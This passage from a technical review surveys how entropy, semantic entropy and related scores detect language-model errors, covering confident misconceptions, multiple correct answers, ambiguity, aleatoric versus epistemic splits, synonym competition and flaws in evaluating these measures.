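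Entropy is especially poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones when questions target common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text may give it consistently, which produces low entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such questions. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92.

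A missing definition has a similar effect. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked questions that depend on a special meaning of a term, and tested three warning signs on 456 of them: disagreement among ten sampled answers, the entropy of those answers over fixed options, and the model's stated confidence. None gave much warning that the definition was missing. Without the definitions, the confidence score of one model, Jev, identified errors with an AUROC of about 0.64. The score identified errors well once Jev had the definitions, but the questions Jev got wrong had also changed.

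Some of the strongest models of early 2026 still make mistakes on facts they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked questions that depend on two facts, and tested separately whether the model knew each fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 2.6% of the time when it knew both facts and 28% of the time when it knew only one. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 6.3% and 37%. Wrong answers usually had lower confidence than right ones, but their confidence was often still high. In one mode of a DeepSeek model, right and wrong answers had almost the same average confidence.

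Readers who see only the text of an answer can tell little from its wording about whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used a hedge such as "probably" in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that training models to admit ignorance also makes entropy less useful, because the models then give more firm refusals, which have low entropy too. Refusals are easy to filter out by reading them, but the paper also reports that on requests for citations, entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, and only looking up the source would help there.

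Comparing several models can catch some errors that one model's entropy misses. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), other models disagreed more with a model's consistent answers when those answers were wrong than when they were right. Comparing models can't catch a myth that all of them have learned.

### Knowledge that the output doesn't show

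The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks a fact because its output gives the right answer little probability. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the knowledge in a model's output with the knowledge in its internal states. For each question they collected many possible answers, and defined knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which a score ranks the correct answer higher:

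K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

The researchers could then compute K for the same answers using different scores. Three external scores used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states.

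The study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers for each. It used versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score than with the best external one for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

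One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma assigned a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and 0.012 to Volvo. The intended answer, Volvo Buses, never came up in 1,000 samples. Gemma's output suggested fairly high confidence in a wrong answer. However, the classifier ranked Volvo Buses and Volvo above all four wrong answers, so K was 8 out of 8 pairs, compared with 3 out of 8 when computed from the answers' probabilities.

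For about 9% of all questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Low entropy on a wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the correct one, and low entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct either.

Ranking a correct answer highly is easier than producing it, though, so K measures something closer to recognition than to recall. Choosing among the sampled answers with the classifier gave only a small practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to lists that lacked it, but a user with a new question couldn't do that.

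A model's internal states may not show that a fact it has learned is wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research in which a model's internal states looked the same whether it had recalled a wrong fact or given a correct answer. This is compatible with the result from Gekhman and colleagues, which concerns correct facts that a model has learned but seldom states.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of the information that seems hidden inside a model is already in its output probabilities. They asked the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A classifier trained on the model's internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, while the lead of "YES" over "NO" in the output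 scores achieved 0.89. The lead was smaller for invalid conclusions, but "YES" always stayed ahead. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the classifier's AUROC advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

The task was logic, so the result may not carry over to facts about record labels. Gekhman and colleagues also found a gap when they compared their classifier with output scores. But the logic experiment does offer some support for entropy. There were two possible answers and the model always gave "YES" the higher probability, so a smaller lead for "YES" meant higher entropy. Ranking the 1,200 answers by entropy would therefore have separated the wrong ones from the right ones with the same AUROC of 0.89, even though the model's answers were no better than chance.

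## High entropy that does not come from ignorance

Entropy can be high even when a model knows the answer. This happens when a question is unclear, when it has several correct answers, or when the same answer can be given under different names or in more or less detail. Researchers have tried to distinguish this entropy from entropy caused by ignorance, with limited success so far.

### Several correct answers

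Germany has nine neighbours. If a model knows all of them and splits its probability equally among them for "Germany shares a border with [MASK]", its answer entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A model that knows only about France and always gives that answer has an entropy of 0, so the better-informed model looks less certain. Portugal has one neighbour, Spain. A model that spreads its probability evenly over nine countries for Portugal also has an entropy of about 3.17 bits, but because it doesn't know the answer.

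In real models, high entropy usually comes from both ignorance and the existence of several correct answers. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) tested BERT on seven relations that often have several correct answers, such as a country's neighbours or a person's occupations. It ranked BERT's candidate answers and looked for the cutoff with the best F1, a score that combines the share of kept answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are kept. For "[X] and [MASK] share a border", BERT's top answer was correct for 85% of countries, but the best possible cutoff gave an F1 of only 73%. The average F1 over all seven relations was 61%.

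About 27% of the correct answers ranked below the best cutoff, and another 28% never appeared among BERT's candidates. The paper doesn't report entropies, but its results imply that BERT's probability for these relations is split between right and wrong answers, which contribute to entropy in the same way.

### Answers at different levels of detail

J. K. Rowling was born in Yate, a town in the English county of Gloucestershire. A model that gives "Yate", "Gloucestershire" and "England" a third of the probability each has an entropy of 1.58 bits, although all three answers are correct and none of that entropy reflects uncertainty about where she was born. The example comes from *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which uses more than 20,000 prompts built from Wikidata, each with two correct answers that differ in detail. The paper measures how often a model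 gives the more specific answer the higher probability, then repeats the test with the subject hidden, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". The table gives the results for the larger BERT.

| Relation | Example of the two answers | More specific answer preferred | With the subject hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | London, England | 57% | 66% |
| Occupation | singer, musician | 72% | 79% |
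| Location | Victoria, Australia | 42% | 10% |
| Subclass | vessel, vehicle | 77% | 49% |
| Part of | mouth, head | 67% | 48% |

Averaged over the relations, the five models in the study preferred the more specific answer in 57% to 63% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. These figures show that a template like "[X] is located in [MASK]" doesn't specify how detailed the answer should be. They count only which answer each model preferred, so they don't measure how evenly BERT divided its probability within a single prompt.

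The results for locations suggest that using knowledge can raise entropy. With the subject hidden, BERT preferred the broader answer in 90% of pairs, and naming the subject reduced this to 58%. If naming a river changed a model's probabilities from 0.9 for Australia and 0.1 for Victoria to 0.5 for each, the entropy would rise from 0.47 to 1 bit because the model had used the river's name to find a more precise answer.

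Huang and colleagues made BERT's answers more specific by adding "which" clauses to the end of the prompt. The clause "which is a country", used by Linzbach and colleagues, may work similarly by fixing the level of detail. For Rowling, it could move all the probability to England and lower the entropy from 1.58 bits to 0, although the model would have no more information about her birth. This may explain some of the fall in entropy that Linzbach and colleagues found with clauses.

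### Synonyms that share probability

A single answer can also have several names. A model that puts all its probability on the United States might split it into 50% for "USA", 25% for "United States" and 25% for "America". The entropy over these strings is 1.5 bits, even though the entropy over countries is 0.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and showed that it can change which answer a model appears to choose. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rare form "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. Another question was what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. The only sensible option was "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability went to "bathtub", which wasn't on the list.

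Their remedy divides the probability of an answer after the full question by its probability after a short, general prompt:

corrected score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | general prompt)

A rare name has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. The method resembles the corrections for biased templates. For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it had the best or joint best accuracy on most of the 16 test sets.

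Holtzman and colleagues argue that competition between names is the main reason plain probabilities do worse. To test this, they reversed the questions in COPA, which ask for the more plausible cause or effect. They compared how well "it was crowded, so" and "it was 3 AM, so" predict "the bar closed", rather than comparing two continuations of "The bar closed because". Only one string is scored, so no synonyms can compete with it. But reversing the questions raised accuracy for only four of the eight models and lowered it for three, including the largest. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the correction. This is weak support for their explanation, although they suggest that the reversed sentences may sound less natural.

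*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives an upper limit on how often synonyms can change a model's top answer. They can't change it if the probability left for all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, 0.1 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would only reach 0.45. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, synonyms could have changed no more than 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions.

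The effect on entropy is limited for the same reason. In the example, the entropy over the two options is 0.96 bits after renormalising. It would be 0.99 bits if all the leftover probability belonged to "puddle", and 0.93 bits if it all belonged to "whirlpool bath". Synonyms therefore matter little when the candidates hold nearly all the probability, which is another reason to report the share they hold.

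### Unclear questions

The answer to "Who is the president of this country?" depends on which country the speaker means. A model that considers four countries equally likely, and knows all four presidents, has an answer entropy of 2 bits. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) computed entropy over the points of rating scales in tasks such as recognising figurative language. Entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items than for easy ones.

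Models often answer an unclear question as if it had only one meaning. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of ambiguity with those of having several correct answers. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it.

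They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used each measure to discard the least certain answers and scored it by how much this improved the accuracy of the rest. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding the wrong answers first scores 1. For unclear questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct, and the models almost never made one.

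| Questions | Average entropy per token | Semantic entropy | Confidence stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Several correct answers | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All three kinds | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

All 16 measures did worse when the test went beyond questions with one correct answer. When a question had several correct answers, the uncertainty of right answers rose. Unclear questions, however, produced lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions did, because the models tended to interpret them the same way each time. High entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of an unclear question either.

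### Splitting total entropy into two parts

The usual way to describe these cases is to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, so better training or more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and remains however much the model learns. (The names come from the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for dice.)

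To separate them, researchers vary something while keeping the question fixed, and see how much the answers change. Let z be whatever they vary, such as the model or the wording. The total entropy is the entropy of the average answer distribution over all versions. It is the marginal entropy again, but over versions of one question instead of many inputs. Since mutual information is marginal entropy minus average entropy,

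total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

The mutual information is high when the versions disagree. The split holds for any choice of z, but which part counts as epistemic depends on what z is.

Traditionally, z is the model. Researchers train several networks on the same data from different starting points. If two networks each give France and Texas 50%, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. The uncertainty counts as aleatoric because both networks give the same split. If one network gives France 100% and the other gives Texas 100%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is mutual information. This uncertainty counts as epistemic because networks that had learned the truth would give the same probabilities.

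Training several large language models is expensive, and most users have only one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that with a single model the mutual information is always zero, so the formula labels all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks the fact.

### Varying the clarification

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the model fixed and vary the question. A language model writes clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US", and the model under test answers each clarified question. Disagreement between these answers counts as aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the question's ambiguity, and the entropy that remains after clarification counts as epistemic. These labels are the reverse of those used with an ensemble of models, where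 disagreement between the models counts as epistemic.

Suppose a question about the president could refer to the US or France with equal probability. For each country, the model gives the right president 90% and a predecessor 10%, so the average entropy is 0.47 bits. The combined distribution gives two names 45% each and two others 5% each, and its entropy is 1.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference of 1 bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely countries.

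Hou and colleagues tested whether the mutual information could identify ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset labeled for ambiguity. Semantic entropy, which measures only total uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The mutual information reached 0.72 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications. They also tried the traditional split, using different sets of solved examples in place of different models. The part meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both clear and ambiguous questions, so it did not distinguish them.

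The method assumes that an unclear question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. "Name a country that borders Germany" needs no clarification, so the method would count all 3.17 bits of a well-informed model's entropy as epistemic. The method also misses confident errors. If a model gives one wrong name for each country with certainty, the average entropy is 0, so the method detects no epistemic uncertainty. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which uses the same split, warns that a generated clarification may not remove all the ambiguity.

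Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that the model's ignorance distorts the aleatoric part as well. The question "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the American or the British version. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both, so the mutual information is 0 even though the question is ambiguous. Conversely, the model may give different answers to two clarifications with the same meaning, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

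They therefore leave out the answers, group the clarifications by meaning, and compute entropy over the groups. On three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that use answers. The gain is small, but the method needs between 1/26 and 1/4 as much generated text. It also counts ambiguity that doesn't change the answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so a user who only wants its name doesn't need to choose.

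### Varying the paraphrase

A paraphrase keeps a question's meaning, so it should not change the answer distribution. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, treat any disagreement between paraphrases as epistemic uncertainty. For example, they reword "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

Suppose a model gives Campbell-Bannerman, the correct answer, 90% and Asquith 10% for one wording, and the reverse for the other. Each wording alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which suggests the model is fairly sure. The total entropy across both wordings is 1 bit, so the mutual information between wording and answer is 0.53 bits. Sampling from several paraphrases reveals doubt that a single wording hides, and Cox and colleagues report that it made uncertainty a better predictor of errors without lowering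 accuracy. They measure the variance of numerical representations of the answers instead of entropy, because answers can be partly similar, but this variance splits into two parts in the same way.

They call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, but that label is harder to defend. A model that has never heard of Balfour might give the two names 50% each under every wording. The mutual information between wording and answer is then 0, so the full bit of entropy counts as aleatoric, although it comes entirely from ignorance. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses the same disagreement between paraphrases to measure ambiguity in the input, which is usually considered aleatoric.

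| What varies | Desirable mutual information with the answer | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as Paris or Rome | High, if the correct answers differ | None |
| The paraphrase | Low | Epistemic for Cox and colleagues, input ambiguity in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* |
| The clarification | High, if the meanings have different answers | Aleatoric |
| The model | Low | Epistemic |

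A good prompt needs answers that vary little between paraphrases and a lot between inputs. The second condition is necessary because a template that always gives the same answer also produces no disagreement between paraphrases.

### Can entropy detect ignorance when several answers are right?

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a way to tell whether a model is guessing or knows several correct answers. The method, iterative prompting, asks the question again with an earlier answer included in the prompt. Suppose a model first gives A and B 50% each. The entropy of that answer is 1 bit whether the model is guessing or knows that both are correct. If it knows that both are correct, mentioning A should make little difference to its second answer, so the mutual information between the two answers is close to 0. If it is guessing, it may repeat whichever answer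 it sees, which makes the mutual information 1 bit.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tests this method and several others. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as H(P), the entropy of the true answer distribution P, and epistemic uncertainty as KL(P‖Q), the KL divergence of P from the model's distribution Q. They sum to the expected log loss.

When a question has only one correct answer, H(P) is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy therefore guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. For example, if two candidate answers have an entropy of 0.9 bits, neither can have a probability above about 68%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.55 bits. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty for a single question, but a model with a low average loss can't often be sure of a wrong answer.

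When a question has several correct answers, entropy no longer indicates epistemic uncertainty. If Q gives four answers 25% each, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 when all four are equally correct and 2 bits when only one is. Q is the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses Q alone can distinguish them. Disagreement between models can't distinguish them either. Four models that each put all their probability on a different answer have the highest possible mutual information, but their average is exactly right if the four answers are equally correct.

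To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues estimated true answer distributions from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so their probabilities in P are 67% and 33%. The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553. They used TriviaQA for questions with a single answer. The next table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training.

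| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy on the questions it was designed for. Tomov and colleagues argue that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how misleading context affects models. A model may repeat an answer from the prompt even if it has learned others, or be unaffected by a hint even if it hasn't learned the answer.

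Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is also stricter than most users need. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.29 bits because its probabilities differ from the counts in Wikipedia, but every answer it gives is correct. Its low entropy counts as a failure in this test, although it would be a good guide for someone who wants the name of one princess. Goloburda and colleagues accepted any correct answer, and in their test the score for semantic entropy dropped from 0.59 to 0.43, still far better than chance. Entropy is therefore less useful for finding errors when a question has several correct answers, but the results in the table overstate the problem for users who need only one.

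### Objections to the split

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what information is held fixed. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap when a system sees only one of their features. The uncertainty is aleatoric if no other feature is available, but epistemic if a second feature could be added that separates the classes. Similarly, when a question doesn't specify which country it is about, no amount of training could tell the model, but the person who asked can name it.

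Goloburda and colleagues argue that neither unclear questions nor multiple correct answers fit the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty, because asking for clarification can reduce ambiguity and a choice between correct answers isn't noise. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models, because developers can't use it to trace uncertainty to a particular source. The sources also interact. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* notes that an ambiguous prompt can flatten the answer distribution and so make sampled answers vary more. Its measures of uncertainty from the input, the model's knowledge and the sampling therefore aren't meant to add up to a total.

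*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty more precisely for calibrated models, as the information about the next token that the context contains but the model fails to capture. In the earlier example, a calibrated model always gave France 90% and Texas 10%. Each question had one correct answer, and all 0.47 bits of entropy were epistemic in this sense. But measuring epistemic uncertainty requires knowing how well an ideal reader of the same text would predict the next token, which we can't learn from the model's answer distribution.

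Goloburda and colleagues prefer to sort uncertainty by what a model should do about it. If the model lacks a fact, it should look it up or decline to answer, and if the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means. If several answers are correct and the user wants only one, the model can give any of them, even when its entropy is high.

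## Entropy for answers written as free text

The problem of synonyms is much larger for answers written as free text. A model asked where the composer Francesco Conti was born could write "Florence", "He was born in Florence" or "Conti's birthplace was Florence", and there are too many other variants to list them all as candidates. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that current vocabularies contain well over 100,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²⁵ different answers of only five tokens.

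Length is another difficulty, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 3 tokens has a probability of 0.73 and a surprise of 0.46 bits. An answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and a surprise of 3.04 bits, even though its tokens are just as probable.

### Predictive entropy from samples

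Since entropy is an average surprise, researchers can estimate it without a list. They have the model write M answers to the same question and average the surprise of each answer s:

predictive entropy ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ log₂ p(sᵢ)

The formula needs no weights because more likely answers appear more often among the samples. Soudani and colleagues used this estimate in their experiments with documents.

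Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, applied such estimates to machine translation and speech recognition. To compare outputs of different lengths, they divide each answer's surprise by its number of tokens L:

length-normalised entropy ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

The 3-token and 20-token answers now both score 0.15 bits. Malinin and Gales also describe a steadier estimate, which uses the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step instead of the surprise of the token drawn. If the next token is "Florence" with a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" with a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever token is drawn, while the surprise is 0.15 bits for "Florence" and 3.32 bits for "Rome".

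Dividing by length also distorts the score. Suppose a model is unsure only of the city and gives Florence 50%. The answer "Florence", counted as one token, scores 1 bit. "He was born in Florence" scores 0.2 bits, because the same 1 bit is divided by five tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret the division as an assumption that uncertainty does not depend on length, which holds for some tasks and not for others. In their tests, dividing by length made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, with answers that vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

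### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to remove the differences in wording. The calculation has four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A separate language model judges this, with the question attached to both answers, since "Florence" alone makes no claim.
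3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c).
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

In an example from the paper, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two, which give the same answer, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

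A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores the probabilities and counts samples. Suppose a model gives five answers about Conti.

| Sampled answer | Comparison | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | None | A |
| He was born in Florence | Matches the first answer | A |
| Conti's birthplace was Florence | Matches the first answer | A |
| Rome | Doesn't match A | B |
| He was born in Rome | Doesn't match A, matches B | B |

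Group A has three of the five samples and group B has two, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

or about two effective answers. Counting the five strings separately would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the probabilities are known, they can replace the counts. With 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 for the three Florence answers and 0.15 and 0.05 for the two Rome answers, the groups have 0.40 and 0.20. Dividing by their total gives 2/3 and 1/3, and an entropy of 0.92 bits.

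The 2023 paper's formula for estimating entropy from samples is flawed because it averages the surprise of the groups with equal weight. In the paper's own example of Paris and London, it would give 1.74 bits instead of 0.47. The later version of the method weights each group by its probability.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models from 2022. With the 30-billion-parameter version, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, counting the different meanings among ten samples did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.79. The samples contained 1.89 meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

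### The experiment in *Nature*

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known with a larger study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They set out to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

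The experiments tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, biology and simple mathematics. Each test used 400 questions without any supporting text. For each question, each model wrote ten one-sentence answers at a temperature of 1 to measure entropy, and one at 0.1 that served as its actual answer. GPT-3.5 grouped the ten samples, and GPT-4 decided whether the actual answer matched the reference. The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

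| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the version that counts samples did about as well. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Farquhar and colleagues' method needs no labelled answers, so it doesn't depend on future errors resembling past ones, which they see as a main advantage.

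### Comparisons with simpler scores

Later studies have found smaller advantages for semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), for instance, compared it with scores as simple as answer length. The next table gives the paper's AUROC results for two models, averaged over three datasets. The prompts included solved examples, and another language model judged the answers.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
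|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average surprise per token of one answer | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On these averages, semantic entropy beats the best length score by about 0.02 for each model, although the paper concludes that length often matches or exceeds more complex methods. A different length score is also best for each model, so a user would have to know in advance which to pick.

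Length also affects which answers researchers judge to be right. Many earlier studies used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A right answer in a long sentence shares few words with a one-word reference, so ROUGE may count it as wrong. An uncertainty score that rises with length will then seem to have detected an error. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that a judging method's errors systematically distort the AUROC when they are correlated with the uncertainty score, while random errors only pull it toward 0.5. They also compared seven judging methods with human labels for 450 answers and found that language models used as judges agreed best with people and were least affected by length.

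The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of uncertainty measures. For Mistral on questions from Google searches, without solved examples, *The Illusion of Progress* reports an AUROC of 0.852 for the average surprise per token and 0.836 for semantic entropy when ROUGE is the judge. With a language model as judge, the average surprise per token scores 0.584 and semantic entropy scores 0.729. This casts more doubt on the results of Kuhn and colleagues, who relied mainly on ROUGE, than on those of Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge in their main experiment.

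Santilli and colleagues found that answer length ranked last among their scores when language models judged the answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* still found it competitive, possibly because it counts refusals as errors. A refusal is usually longer than an answer that is just a name, so length would help to detect it.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, testing 46 scores on four tasks with three older models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. No score was reliable on every task. For the same model, the ranking of scores on one task was almost no help in predicting the ranking on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. The seven scores with the highest average AUROC included the probability of the whole answer but not semantic entropy. Agnimo and colleagues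 recommend the probability of the whole answer as a strong baseline that takes little compute.

Aichberger and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this baseline. Entropy follows from scoring predictions by the logarithm of their probability. If a prediction instead scores 0 when the outcome is the most likely answer and 1 otherwise, the corresponding uncertainty is one minus the probability of that answer. They estimate this uncertainty from a single answer, generated by taking the most probable token at every step, and report that the estimate matches or beats methods based on sampling.

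Their score is the free-text version of the highest probability in a cloze test, and it does not group synonyms. In the Conti example, "Florence" has a probability of 0.30 and a surprise of 1.74 bits, even though the model also gives probability to other wordings of the same answer. Choosing the most probable token at each step can also miss the most likely answer. If the first token is "He" with a probability of 40% and "Florence" with 35%, the procedure starts with "He", even if no full sentence starting with "He" has a probability above 20%.

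### Errors in grouping

Semantic entropy depends on grouping the answers correctly. If the model judging entailment wrongly separates short answers from full sentences, the five answers about Conti form four groups, with one, two, one and one samples, and the entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.92 bits.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found weaker results when they gave entailment models pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical. Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a vector, made the opposite error, giving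 an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact. This is a risk for methods such as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by the distance between their vectors.

Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to group answers by meaning. They had a language model mark another model's answers, those of Llama 3.1 to one set of questions, as right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question must mean the same thing, and a right answer must differ in meaning from a wrong one, so the marked answers provided training examples of both kinds. Grouping with this encoder raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726, averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which involved images. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577 to 0.840.

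The low starting score may make the gain look larger than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* reported 0.849 for ordinary semantic entropy on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1, though the models and prompts were different. The encoder also needs answers marked right or wrong for training, which gives up part of the original method's advantage. But the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. The improvement also shows that results depend heavily on a step that most papers treat as a detail.

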